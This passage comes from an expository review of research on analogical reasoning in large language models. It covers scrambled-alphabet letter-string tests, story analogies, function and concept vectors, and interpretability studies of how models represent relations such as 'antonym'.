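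GPT-3 also beat the average of 57 students on Hofstadter's letter-string problems, in which, for example, a b c d becomes a b c e and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. GPT-3 mostly struggled with the same types of problem as the students. It did well on problems that required applying a change in letters to words. For example, if a b c becomes a b d, then cold, cool, warm should become cold, cool, hot. The students did clearly better only on analogies between stories. Webb and his colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

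That version of GPT-3 is no longer available, but anyone can download Mixtral-8x7B, the model that de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) tested in a replication also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the effects on the digit matrices.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, pointed out that the original study had not shown that its letter strings were new to GPT-3. Similar puzzles appear on several websites, and ChatGPT produced examples when Hodel and West asked. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that they had invented the digit matrices and the problems that cross from letters to words. Memorised answers are therefore very unlikely on those problems, but the rules may still be familiar, since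 rows of numbers that go up by one are common in print.

### One problem in two alphabets

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with its conventions altered, so that memorised answers do not help. Hodel and West made one by shuffling the alphabet. The first half of their version runs x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the second half continues with a h v g m u o p d i c s e. They gave this order in the prompt and told the solver to use it. Here is one rule in both alphabets:

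- Normal: a b c d becomes a b c f. What does i j k l become?
- Scrambled: q a h v becomes q a h m. What does k w b f become?

The answers are i j k n and k w b t. One way to reach them goes like this:

| Step | Normal alphabet | Scrambled alphabet | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first two strings | only the last letter changes, from d to f | only the last letter changes, from v to m | analogy |
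| Measure the change | d, e, f: two places | v, g, m: two places | bookkeeping |
| Form a rule | move the last letter on two places | the same | analogy |
| Match the old string to the new one | l corresponds to d | f corresponds to v | analogy |
| Look up the new letter | l, m, n | f, z, t | bookkeeping |

Both columns use the same rule and the same matching. A solver who has grasped the abstraction only needs to use a different list, while one who reverts to the usual alphabet will answer k w b h.

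Hodel and West tested GPT-3 and 121 students on problems that combined the scrambled alphabet with a step of two places. The students did about as well as on ordinary problems. GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent on four of the six rules: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, and repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. It did better on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting. For those, every letter of the answer is already in the string, which suggests that GPT-3's difficulty lay at least partly in finding new letters in the scrambled alphabet.

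Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and GPT models on analogy problems with altered alphabets. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven alphabets at each level, and also made alphabets from symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, about 259 people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. People's accuracy stayed nearly level as the alphabets became less familiar, but the models' accuracy dropped, most of all on symbols.

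The contrast between people and models depends on easy problems, however. When the new string also differed in another way, such as running backwards or doubling each letter, people's scores fell to 36 per cent, compared with 33 for GPT-3 and 27 for GPT-4. Problems this hard provide little evidence about what separates people from the models.

### Is it only counting?

Webb and his colleagues replied that the scrambled problems test counting as well as analogy. To find that m is two places after v, a solver must keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were known to be bad at that. The published version of the reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code.

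GPT-4 used code to track the letters' positions, though nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered. In the problem above, the code converted q a h v into positions 12, 13, 14 and 15 (counting from zero) and found m at position 17. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two positions. It then looked up f, at position 6, and took the letter at position 8, which is t.

GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code. The version that couldn't run code got 21.7 per cent of the problems right, and the version that could got 22.5 per cent when told not to. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning first helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people. The researchers also made up a second scrambled alphabet, in case the first had been in the training data, and the results were nearly the same.

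Even with code available, GPT-4 got nine out of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step. In the tenth, it measured the step and answered correctly.

Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. They argue that solving these problems requires knowing only what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided, not that b is the sixth letter. When they had tested GPT-4 on this directly, it named the next letter in their altered alphabets every time and the previous letter almost every time. But Webb and his colleagues found that GPT-4 could correctly say how far apart two letters were in only 10.8 per cent of cases.

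These findings are compatible because they concern different steps in the table. Naming the letter after f belongs to the last step, looking up, and saying how m relates to v belongs to the second, measuring the change. So GPT-4 could apply a relation that someone had named, but often failed to recognise the same relation between two given letters. I classed that recognition as bookkeeping in the table, and recognising a step of two does take some counting. But on Gentner's account, an analogy starts from relations like this one, so a system that misses them lacks part of the ability to draw analogies. Trouble with counting is a better defence for the rest of the process, because GPT-4 formed the rule and carried it over without help once code had supplied the positions.

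Scoring is also complicated because these puzzles have no uniquely correct answers. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver must change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the scrambled alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But "swap the second and fourth letters" describes the first change just as well, and it gives h a q r j. Of the errors GPT-4 made with code, 38 per cent followed a valid alternative rule of this sort, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Such answers are scored as failures of analogy, though they look more like a preference for a less abstract rule.

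### Moving the blank

Counting can't explain GPT-4's drop in accuracy on altered digit matrices. Lewis and Mitchell kept the digits and rules the same but moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 per cent. GPT-4 had no trouble saying where the blank was in a simple matrix. When Lewis and Mitchell instead replaced the digits with symbols, neither people's accuracy nor GPT-4's changed much.

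Filling in the last cell of a matrix means continuing a text, which is what training prepares a model to do, but filling in a middle cell also requires using the cells that come after it. GPT-4 seems to have solved matrices in a way that was abstract enough to work with different symbols but depended on reading order. This is mixed evidence for premise 2, which requires an abstraction that still works when the symbols or the position of the blank change.

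### Stories with the same causes

Story analogies come closer to what Gentner meant by systematicity, the preference for relations linked by causes. Webb and his colleagues used 18 problems from her research. In one, a principal raises his own salary but refuses a teacher a raise, and the teacher sets fire to the principal's office in revenge. The two candidate matches are about a sailor who wants a holiday. In the first, the captain takes a holiday himself and keeps the crew aboard, so the sailor blows up the captain's cabin. In the second, the sailor gets impatient and attacks the cabin first, and the crew then have to stay and repair the ship. The two candidates have much the same people and events, but only the first has the same chain of causes as the principal's story.

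GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. People scored 78 per cent in either order. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the right story often followed the source almost sentence by sentence, so they rewrote it to remove the resemblance. GPT-4's score then fell from 86 to 72 per cent, and people's from 78 to 70. With so few stories, they could not tell whether GPT-4's score had really fallen more than people's.

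Later models did better on the same stories. Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, ran each problem 100 times, half in each order. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B averaged 85 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 82 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the students in the original study. When the models first wrote hints about the stories, Llama reached 92 per cent and GPT-4o 89 per cent.

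But these scores are hard to trust, because much of the test must be solvable by general resemblance, for people as well as models. In the same paper, Inani and colleagues turned each story into a vector with BERT and picked the candidate whose vector was closer to the source's. This method got 78 per cent of the problems right without matching causes to causes. The stories that were hard for people also mostly differed from those that were hard for models. Only the small GPT-4o-mini, without hints, showed a significant correlation with people (0.53), although 18 stories are too few to rule out weaker correlations.

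Analogy problems can be made harder by including a wrong answer that resembles the original story on the surface. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, used 1,096 problems in which the right story can be a "near" analogy, with a similar setting, or a "far" one, with a different setting. For example, the solver may have to match a story about trouble at work with one about a break-up, and reject another story about trouble at work. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, got 75 to 79 per cent of near analogies right in three of four set-ups. On far analogies they got 41 to 52 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The scores below chance suggest that the wrong story's similar setting misled the models.

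These models have eight billion connections, a tiny fraction of the number in the leading models, and size matters a great deal here. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports ranking scores on the narrative benchmark NARB of about 0.82 out of 1 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but only 0.35 for small Llama models.

### Scrambled alphabets in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) report the most recent figures on letter strings in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. They gave five models the scrambled-alphabet test from the 2025 reply. The test has six rules, each with 100 problems at a step of one place and 100 at a step of two, so every model configuration was tested on 1,200 problems.

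| Model | Correct, one place | Correct, two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in the 2025 study got 51.5 per cent at a step of two. Four of the five models scored well above that, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. At low effort, GPT-5.4 still got 89.33 per cent at a step of one. GPT-4's score of 21.7 per cent was therefore not due to a permanent limit of language models.

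The weakness remains in at least one model, GLM-5.3. Its score halved when the step was doubled, even though this change leaves the analogy the same and adds only a little bookkeeping. Repairing a sequence was the hardest rule for several models. At a step of two, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3 per cent on it and GLM-5.3 scored 7 per cent. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible, because Long and colleagues accept only the intended answer. When GPT-4 ran code on the same rule and step, all ten of its errors followed a valid alternative rule.

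The comparison has acknowledged limits. It covers one scrambled alphabet and six rules, none of them combined. The models ran on their makers' default settings, which allow different amounts of computing, so the ranking compares configurations rather than the models' underlying ability. The human figure comes from other people in an earlier experiment.

Models may also have seen this test in training. Hodel and West devised its shuffled alphabet in 2023, and their problems have been free to download for years. Webb and his colleagues already worried in 2024 that GPT-4 might have seen them. A model trained in 2026 is even more likely to have seen this alphabet, along with papers explaining the six rules. Memorised text would not easily produce 97 per cent on 600 problems, but a retest with a newly shuffled alphabet would take little effort and would settle whether memorisation explains the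 score.

High scores on letter-string puzzles don't carry over to every other kind of puzzle. On *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of abstraction and analogy, only about 16 to 20 per cent of GPT-5.2's individual responses were correct. One comparison in the paper allows a model up to twelve attempts at a problem and a person only one, which shows how much a claim of human-level performance can depend on the scoring.

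### Finding an analogy without being handed one

In all these tests, the tester chooses the two things to compare, just as Hinton chose the compost heap and the bomb. Noticing that an old case is relevant to a new problem is a different skill, and people are not very good at it.

In their classic 1980 experiments, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army among several roads. As *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) recounts, few of them used the story until the experimenters said it might help. With that hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76 per cent found at least part of the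 solution in another.

GPT-3 behaved in much the same way when Webb and his colleagues tested it on the problem. Without the general's story, it suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading the story, it proposed the converging rays and matched the corresponding parts of the two problems. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the general's, it suggested the injection again until the researchers prompted it to consider the earlier stories. This was an informal trial of one model. The puzzle is famous enough to have been in its training text, but GPT-3 did not give the well-known answer until it had read the analogous story.

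Researchers can also let a model choose its own comparisons. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, gave ten models a sentence and asked for analogies from other domains. Even when the prompt asked for ten distinct and varied analogies, the results fell into about two groups on average. Grok-4.5 produced the most groups, with 3.5. Given a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers. Asking for more variety increased it, but the quality of the analogies tended to fall.

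Hinton expects models to contain many analogies that no person has noticed. A model that compares people with books is repeating a proverb, which is weak evidence against his view. Shen and colleagues checked that the models could not fill in missing words from the test sentences, but a stock comparison can be familiar even if the sentence is new. However, a model might have learned many abstractions and still give the best-known example, as most speakers would. The study did not put the same request to people, so it can't show whether models are unusually repetitive.

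### What a correct answer leaves open

Premise 1 is well supported for letter strings. The best models apply simple rules to an alphabet reordered in a way that ordinary text never uses, and do so more reliably than people. The evidence is weaker for far analogies between stories, and comes largely from small models or from tests that a model can partly solve by spotting resemblances. When a model has to find an analogy by itself, there is hardly any evidence that the analogy is new.

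None of this establishes premise 2, because different procedures can produce the answer k w b t. When GPT-4 ran code, a line of Python carried out the rule "move on two places" by adding 2 to a number. GPT-4 had to know what to write, but converting letters to positions is a common programming exercise, so it could have used a familiar routine. A model that reasons in text before answering can likewise write the rule down, and the network then has to represent it only well enough to read the text and continue. A model with three separate mechanisms for continuing series of letters, digits and temperatures might also get the same score as a model with a single concept of succession.

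Low scores are not decisive either, because a wrong answer may come from a missing abstraction, a counting mistake or a different reading of the puzzle. People got barely half the harder scrambled problems right, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept of a successor. Hodel and West make the same point about children, who would do worse than adults on these tests but can certainly reason by analogy.

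Webb and his colleagues agree that a full account has to explain the mechanisms inside the model as well as its behaviour. For this rule, that means finding out whether the network represents the step from d to f and the step from v to m in the same way, and whether its answer depends on that representation.

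## Does a model represent a relation apart from the wording it came in?

Researchers have searched models' activations to find out whether a model has one internal concept of "opposite" or a separate routine for each way of asking. Most of these studies use in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", the model has to find the relation in the first two pairs and apply it to "clean". This is a proportional analogy with one extra example.

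### How to find a function vector

In 2023 two groups found that a single vector can carry most of what such examples convey. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models a few examples followed by a dummy word and an arrow, and saved the residual stream at the arrow from an intermediate layer. They then gave the models a new word and an arrow without examples, and inserted the saved vector at the arrow. Across 18 tasks, this preserved 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models reached with examples. With neither the vector nor examples, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but the vector came from examples like "go → going", the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

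Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. Their method is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on many prompts whose examples all show one relation, such as antonyms. For each head j, average its output at the last position, and call the average āⱼ.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "dirty". The examples no longer show a relation, and the model gives the right answer less often.
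3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, P(answer | head j replaced) − P(answer).
4. Average this effect over many tasks, pick the heads with the largest effects, and add up their average outputs for the relation in question: v = Σ āⱼ.

The sum v is the function vector. For GPT-J, a 2021 model with 448 attention heads, Todd and colleagues used the top ten. They added v to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed a single word with no examples. Accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. In the larger Llama 2 70B it rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. (These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples.)

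The vector seemed to represent the relation itself, because it also worked in sentences quite unlike the examples. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never gave the antonym of x, but with the antonym vector added, it did so 68 per cent of the time. A fixed step like the one from "king" to "queen" in word2vec cannot capture a relation that holds both ways, as antonymy does, so the vector was not a step of that kind. It worked when the researchers added it in the early and middle layers but lost its effect in the late ones, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers.

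Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. For prompts that list countries, Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first", subtracted the one for "repeat the first" and added the one for "repeat the last". The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the model was given ten examples. The corresponding sum for antonyms worked only 7 per cent of the time.

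Todd and colleagues described function vectors as representations of "function abstractions", and later papers often treated them as encoding the concept itself. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports extracting function vectors from newer models, but the vectors did not make Google's Gemma 3 perform a task without examples.

The 2023 experiments took a vector from one kind of prompt and showed that it worked in others. This does not show that the model has an internal abstraction of the relation, which would require it to form the same representation when the relation is presented in a different kind of prompt.

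### One relation in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested that requirement on seven relations: antonym, synonym, category (apple, fruit), cause and effect (rain, wet), translation, past tense and plural. Each relation came in three formats. Two were open-ended lists of word pairs, one in English and one in French or Spanish. The third was an English multiple-choice quiz, in which the examples and the final question each had four options. For the antonym of "unveil", the options were "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", and the correct response was the letter d. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all. The models were Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 72 billion.

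Opiełka and colleagues ranked every attention head by the causal effect described above, averaged over all three formats. They made a second ranking using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they measured the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, then checked whether it was higher for pairs that shared a relation, regardless of format.

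Here is the calculation for four prompts and two heads, with invented cosines:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| category open-ended, category multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| antonym open-ended, category open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| antonym multiple-choice, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
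| antonym open-ended, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| antonym multiple-choice, category open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A head's score is the rank correlation between its column and the column of ones and zeros. Head A scores 0.87 because its output depends mostly on the relation, while Head B scores −0.5 because its output depends on the format. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

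In all four models, none of the top five heads for causal effect was among the top five for similarity, so the heads with the greatest causal effect are not the ones that represent relations most consistently. This lack of overlap is not surprising in a large model. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, and two random lists of five would almost never share one. Longer lists do overlap. In Llama 3.1 70B, six heads appear in both top hundreds, when about two would be expected by chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has far fewer heads, 39 do.

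Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (cosine close to zero) between the open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Within one type of format, they were very similar even across relations, with an average cosine of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped by relation, though they kept some trace of the format. The multiple-choice function vectors still grouped together when the model had to answer with a word, so having to answer with a letter does not explain the difference between formats.

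Nearly orthogonal function vectors can still share a part. Suppose, for illustration, that each vector is the sum of a relation part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, with all the parts at right angles to one another. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine of 9/10, and one relation in two formats has a cosine of 1/10. This reproduces the reported pattern, even though every vector for "antonym" contains the same antonym part.

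Some of the paper's own results fit this reading. Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open-ended English ones. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points on average, so its output must carry information about the relation that is useful in both formats. Patching in the opposite direction raised it by only 2 points. The most influential heads in these tests were still mostly function-vector heads, and never the top concept-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors do represent the relation, but at a lower level of abstraction, closer to "antonym in multiple choice" than to "antonym".

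### What happens to "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested how the two kinds of vector affect an answer by writing ambiguous prompts that mixed three antonym pairs with two English-to-French translations. One prompt ended with the word "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the beginning of the French word for salty, and only 2 per cent to the antonym "sweet".

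The researchers had made a function vector and a concept vector from antonym prompts in each of the three formats. They then added one of these vectors, scaled up tenfold, to the residual stream. The table shows which continuations gained most, in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
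| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The English function vector raised "sweet" to about 58 per cent, the best result in the table. The French function vector produced the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for sweet, and raised "sweet" itself by at most 3 points. The multiple-choice function vector had almost no effect on "sweet" and made the model open a bracket, as if to answer "(d)". The concept vector favoured "sweet" in every case.

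The French function vector leads the model to a correct antonym, so it carries the relation. It also carries some information about language, though not specifically about French, since function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models' answers towards French almost as strongly. With concept vectors, the prompt determines the language of the answer. In a Spanish version of the test, a concept vector taken from English antonyms pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as *muerto* (dead) for *vivo* (alive).

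"Salty" is a favourable example, and the averages are less clear. Over 100 prompts for each relation, function vectors had the larger effect when they came from the same format as the prompt. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the source. They also did little in prompts with no examples. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), reported that function vectors produced the right answer in such prompts 58 per cent of the time in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 2 per cent for concept vectors. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, but not to introduce one.

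### Does the abstraction do any work?

These models therefore contain a fairly abstract representation of "antonym", but it is not the main cause of their answers. This is a problem for premise 2, which says that success requires an internal abstraction. Someone could find the abstraction in a successful model and conclude that it explains the success, when the success depends mostly on heads whose outputs vary heavily with format. In Li and colleagues' terms, the concept vector is a readable representation of the relation, but the case that it is causal is weak.

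The 2025 paper also found that the model's concept vector often matched the correct relation even on open-ended prompts that the model got wrong, so representing the relation was not enough to produce a right answer. For example, a model might represent the antonym relation shown in the examples but still fail to produce the antonym of the word in question.

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for the split. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which apply it. Or the concept-vector heads might be a backup that the model seldom needs. If the first explanation is right, the abstraction is an essential early step, but we would then expect patching to have shown a larger effect from the concept-vector heads than it did.

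A follow-up from the same group suggests they do contribute. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested 17 models on patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which continues with "risk". They switched off more and more heads, starting at the top of each ranking, and compared the drop in performance with that from switching off the same number at random. Removing function-vector heads reduced performance by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal, compared with up to 20.7 points more for concept-vector heads.

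The concept-vector heads were about half as important by this measure. But that peak came after almost a fifth of all the heads in a model had been removed. Two lists that long share many heads even by chance, so some of the damage may come from removing function-vector heads that were on both. Repeating patterns are also a different kind of relation from antonyms.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found shared representations that do affect the answer. They compared prompts that state a task ("The antonym of push is") with prompts that show it through examples, and translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most favoured. For antonyms, some heads produced "opposite" or "reverse", which name the relation rather than the answer. On average, 73 per cent of the heads that named a task did so in both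 styles of prompt.

These heads also affected the model's answers. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs on prompts about capitals and inserted the average into a prompt that said only "Japan:". Across 17 tasks, insertions of this kind recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of the model's performance, whichever style of prompt the outputs came from. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

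The heads also help explain mistakes. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", a model answered "America" instead of the intended answer, Dodge, the car's maker. The Hwasong-6 example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country of origin. Such examples strengthened the heads that name the country relation and weakened those that name the maker relation.

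This is better evidence for premise 2 than the concept vectors are, because the same representation appears in two kinds of prompt and influences the answer in both. But neither kind of prompt was multiple choice, the format where function vectors diverge most. The test for a head was also lenient, since a head passed if its top ten words included a suitable one on at least a tenth of the prompts. And the method can only find relations that have a convenient name, such as "opposite", so it might miss the causal pattern shared by two stories about revenge.

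### "Small" in three languages

Models seem to abstract from a change of language more easily than from a change of question format. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, responded when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's activations down into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as size or a request for an antonym. Different groups of features represented the operation (antonym), the operand (small) and the language.

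To test this, they suppressed one group at a time and inserted a substitute:

| Part replaced | Substitute | What the model then produced |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "synonym" for "antonym" | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "hot" for "small" | an antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | another language | an antonym of "small" in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. If the model had separate routines for antonyms in English and Chinese, a feature taken from English prompts should have failed in Chinese or produced an English word. The experiment is therefore causal evidence that the model represents the relation separately from both the word and the language.

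The separation is imperfect. The researchers had to insert the synonym features at six times their usual strength, well outside the normal range. Of 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were important influences on the answer in all three. English also acted somewhat like a default language. One step, from "antonym" to "large", seemed to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the method could not trace.

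Other results on language support the same conclusion. In the 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues found that even function vectors grouped by relation across languages, as long as the questions were open-ended. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues found that function vectors taken from translation out of English into one language also helped with translation into others. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar transfer for recognising emotions.

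These findings are compatible with the French function vector that turned "salty" into *sucré*, because a vector summed from several heads can contain both "antonym" and "answer in a foreign language" even if the model represents them separately. The Claude experiment shows that researchers can isolate the two parts. But all its prompts contained the same question in the same form, so it doesn't show whether Claude would use the same antonym features in a multiple-choice quiz.

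### Before and after

The 2025 paper used the same similarity analysis to search for "next" and "previous", which look at least as simple as "antonym". One task used familiar lists, in which Tuesday follows Monday and b follows a. Two others asked for an item beside a star in a jumble of letters or words. For example, in ". big mask . * control . house", the word after the star is "control".

No head in the Llama models represented "next" and "previous" consistently across these tasks. The highest score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for verbal relations such as antonym. Yet Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 98 per cent of the list questions and 62 per cent of the questions with a star. It apparently did so without a shared representation, at least of the linear kind the method can detect.

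This is direct evidence against "requires" in premise 2, but the tasks may be less alike than the shared word "next" makes them seem. Naming the day after Monday means recalling a memorised list, whereas finding the word after a star means searching the prompt. People might also do the two tasks in different ways, even though they use "next" for both.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that the lack of a shared concept hurts performance. They gave Llama 3.1 70B letter-string problems with Lewis and Mitchell's altered alphabets. It solved 35 per cent with the normal alphabet, 10 per cent with two letters moved and none with ten or more moved. The concept vectors for these problems formed separate groups from those for the familiar lists. So this model does not appear to represent a step in the normal alphabet and a step in a scrambled one as the same relation. But it could hardly solve the scrambled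 problems, so the important question now is what happens inside the 2026 models that solve most of them.

### Do models know more than they say?

If a model can represent a relation without using it, it may have learned more than its answers show. McGovern and colleagues report what looks like a dramatic example from their benchmark NARB, which covers rhetorical parallels and analogies between stories.

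The rhetorical part uses 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, in which an expert had marked phrases that mirror one another. In one passage, for example, satiety thirsts, strength weakens, health suffers wounds and life dies. The task is to take one such phrase and rank other phrases from the same sermon so that its partners come first. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if every partner ranks above all the other phrases. McGovern and colleagues compared probes trained on a small Llama model's activations with the answers models gave when asked to rate the candidate phrases.

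| Method | Rhetorical parallels | Story analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Distance in the text alone | 0.98 | not applicable |

The distance between phrases is a simpler explanation for the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 than the small model recognising rhetorical parallels but being unable to report them. Mirrored phrases usually stand next to each other, so a method that ignores the words and picks the nearest phrases scores 0.98 (last row), better than the probe. Adding the activations to the distance raised the score only from 0.9843 to 0.9845.

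The probe could easily have picked up the same clue. The researchers ran each whole sermon through the model before extracting the vectors for its phrases, and neighbouring phrases share much of their context. Even without any training, the cosine between two phrases' vectors scored 0.89. When McGovern and colleagues prompted the models, they shuffled 20 candidates to remove clues about position, so only the probe's test could be solved by location. Much of what the probe found in the model may be information about which phrases are close together.

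The prompted score is doubtful too. The small Llama models rated a true partner above a false one only 47 or 48 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. Models of that size may be unable to follow an instruction to rate 20 Latin phrases on a scale from 0 to 10. These results don't prove that the activations lack information about rhetoric, and the high scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that shuffled phrases still contain enough information to tell true partners from false ones. A fairer test would give the probe false candidates that are as close to the original phrase as the true ones.

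Story analogies don't have this problem, because each candidate is a separate story. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. For example, a story about a company takeover and one about a burnt turkey can both illustrate "Hindsight is always twenty-twenty". On this task, the gap between probing and prompting disappears. The prompted Llama models again did no better than chance at telling a true analogy from a false one, so their score of 0.35 is probably close to what guessing would get. The probe did only slightly better than the untrained cosine, which scored 0.32, and no layer stood out.

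The small models therefore show little sign of hidden knowledge about story analogies. McGovern and colleagues could only prompt GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, because probing activations requires the weights, which the makers of those models do not publish.

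## How does a model carry a relation from one case to another?

To complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", a model has to extract "author of" from the first pair and then apply it to *1984*, and it could fail at either step. Researchers have followed this process inside transformers using facts about books and music, an invented system of entities, and strings of meaningless word fragments.

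### Where the first pair leaves its mark

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on proportional analogies built from real facts, such as *Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell. The researchers started with 50,000 analogies and filtered them separately for each model. They kept an analogy only if the model could finish both "The author of *Persuasion* is" and "The author of *1984* is", because otherwise a wrong answer might come from not knowing the facts. They also dropped it if the model produced "George Orwell" after "*1984* is to" alone, or after the full prompt with Jane Austen's name missing, because then it did not need the first pair. This left at most 2,600 analogies for any model. The models completed only 43 to 57 per cent of these correctly, although they could state both facts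 when asked directly.

To find where the answer comes from, Lee and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to one earlier position at a time, over a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" did the most damage, mainly in the middle and upper layers, while blocking *Persuasion* made almost no difference. This fits the transformer's design, in which each position can draw only on what comes before it. The position of "Jane Austen" is therefore the first place where the model can combine the book with its author.

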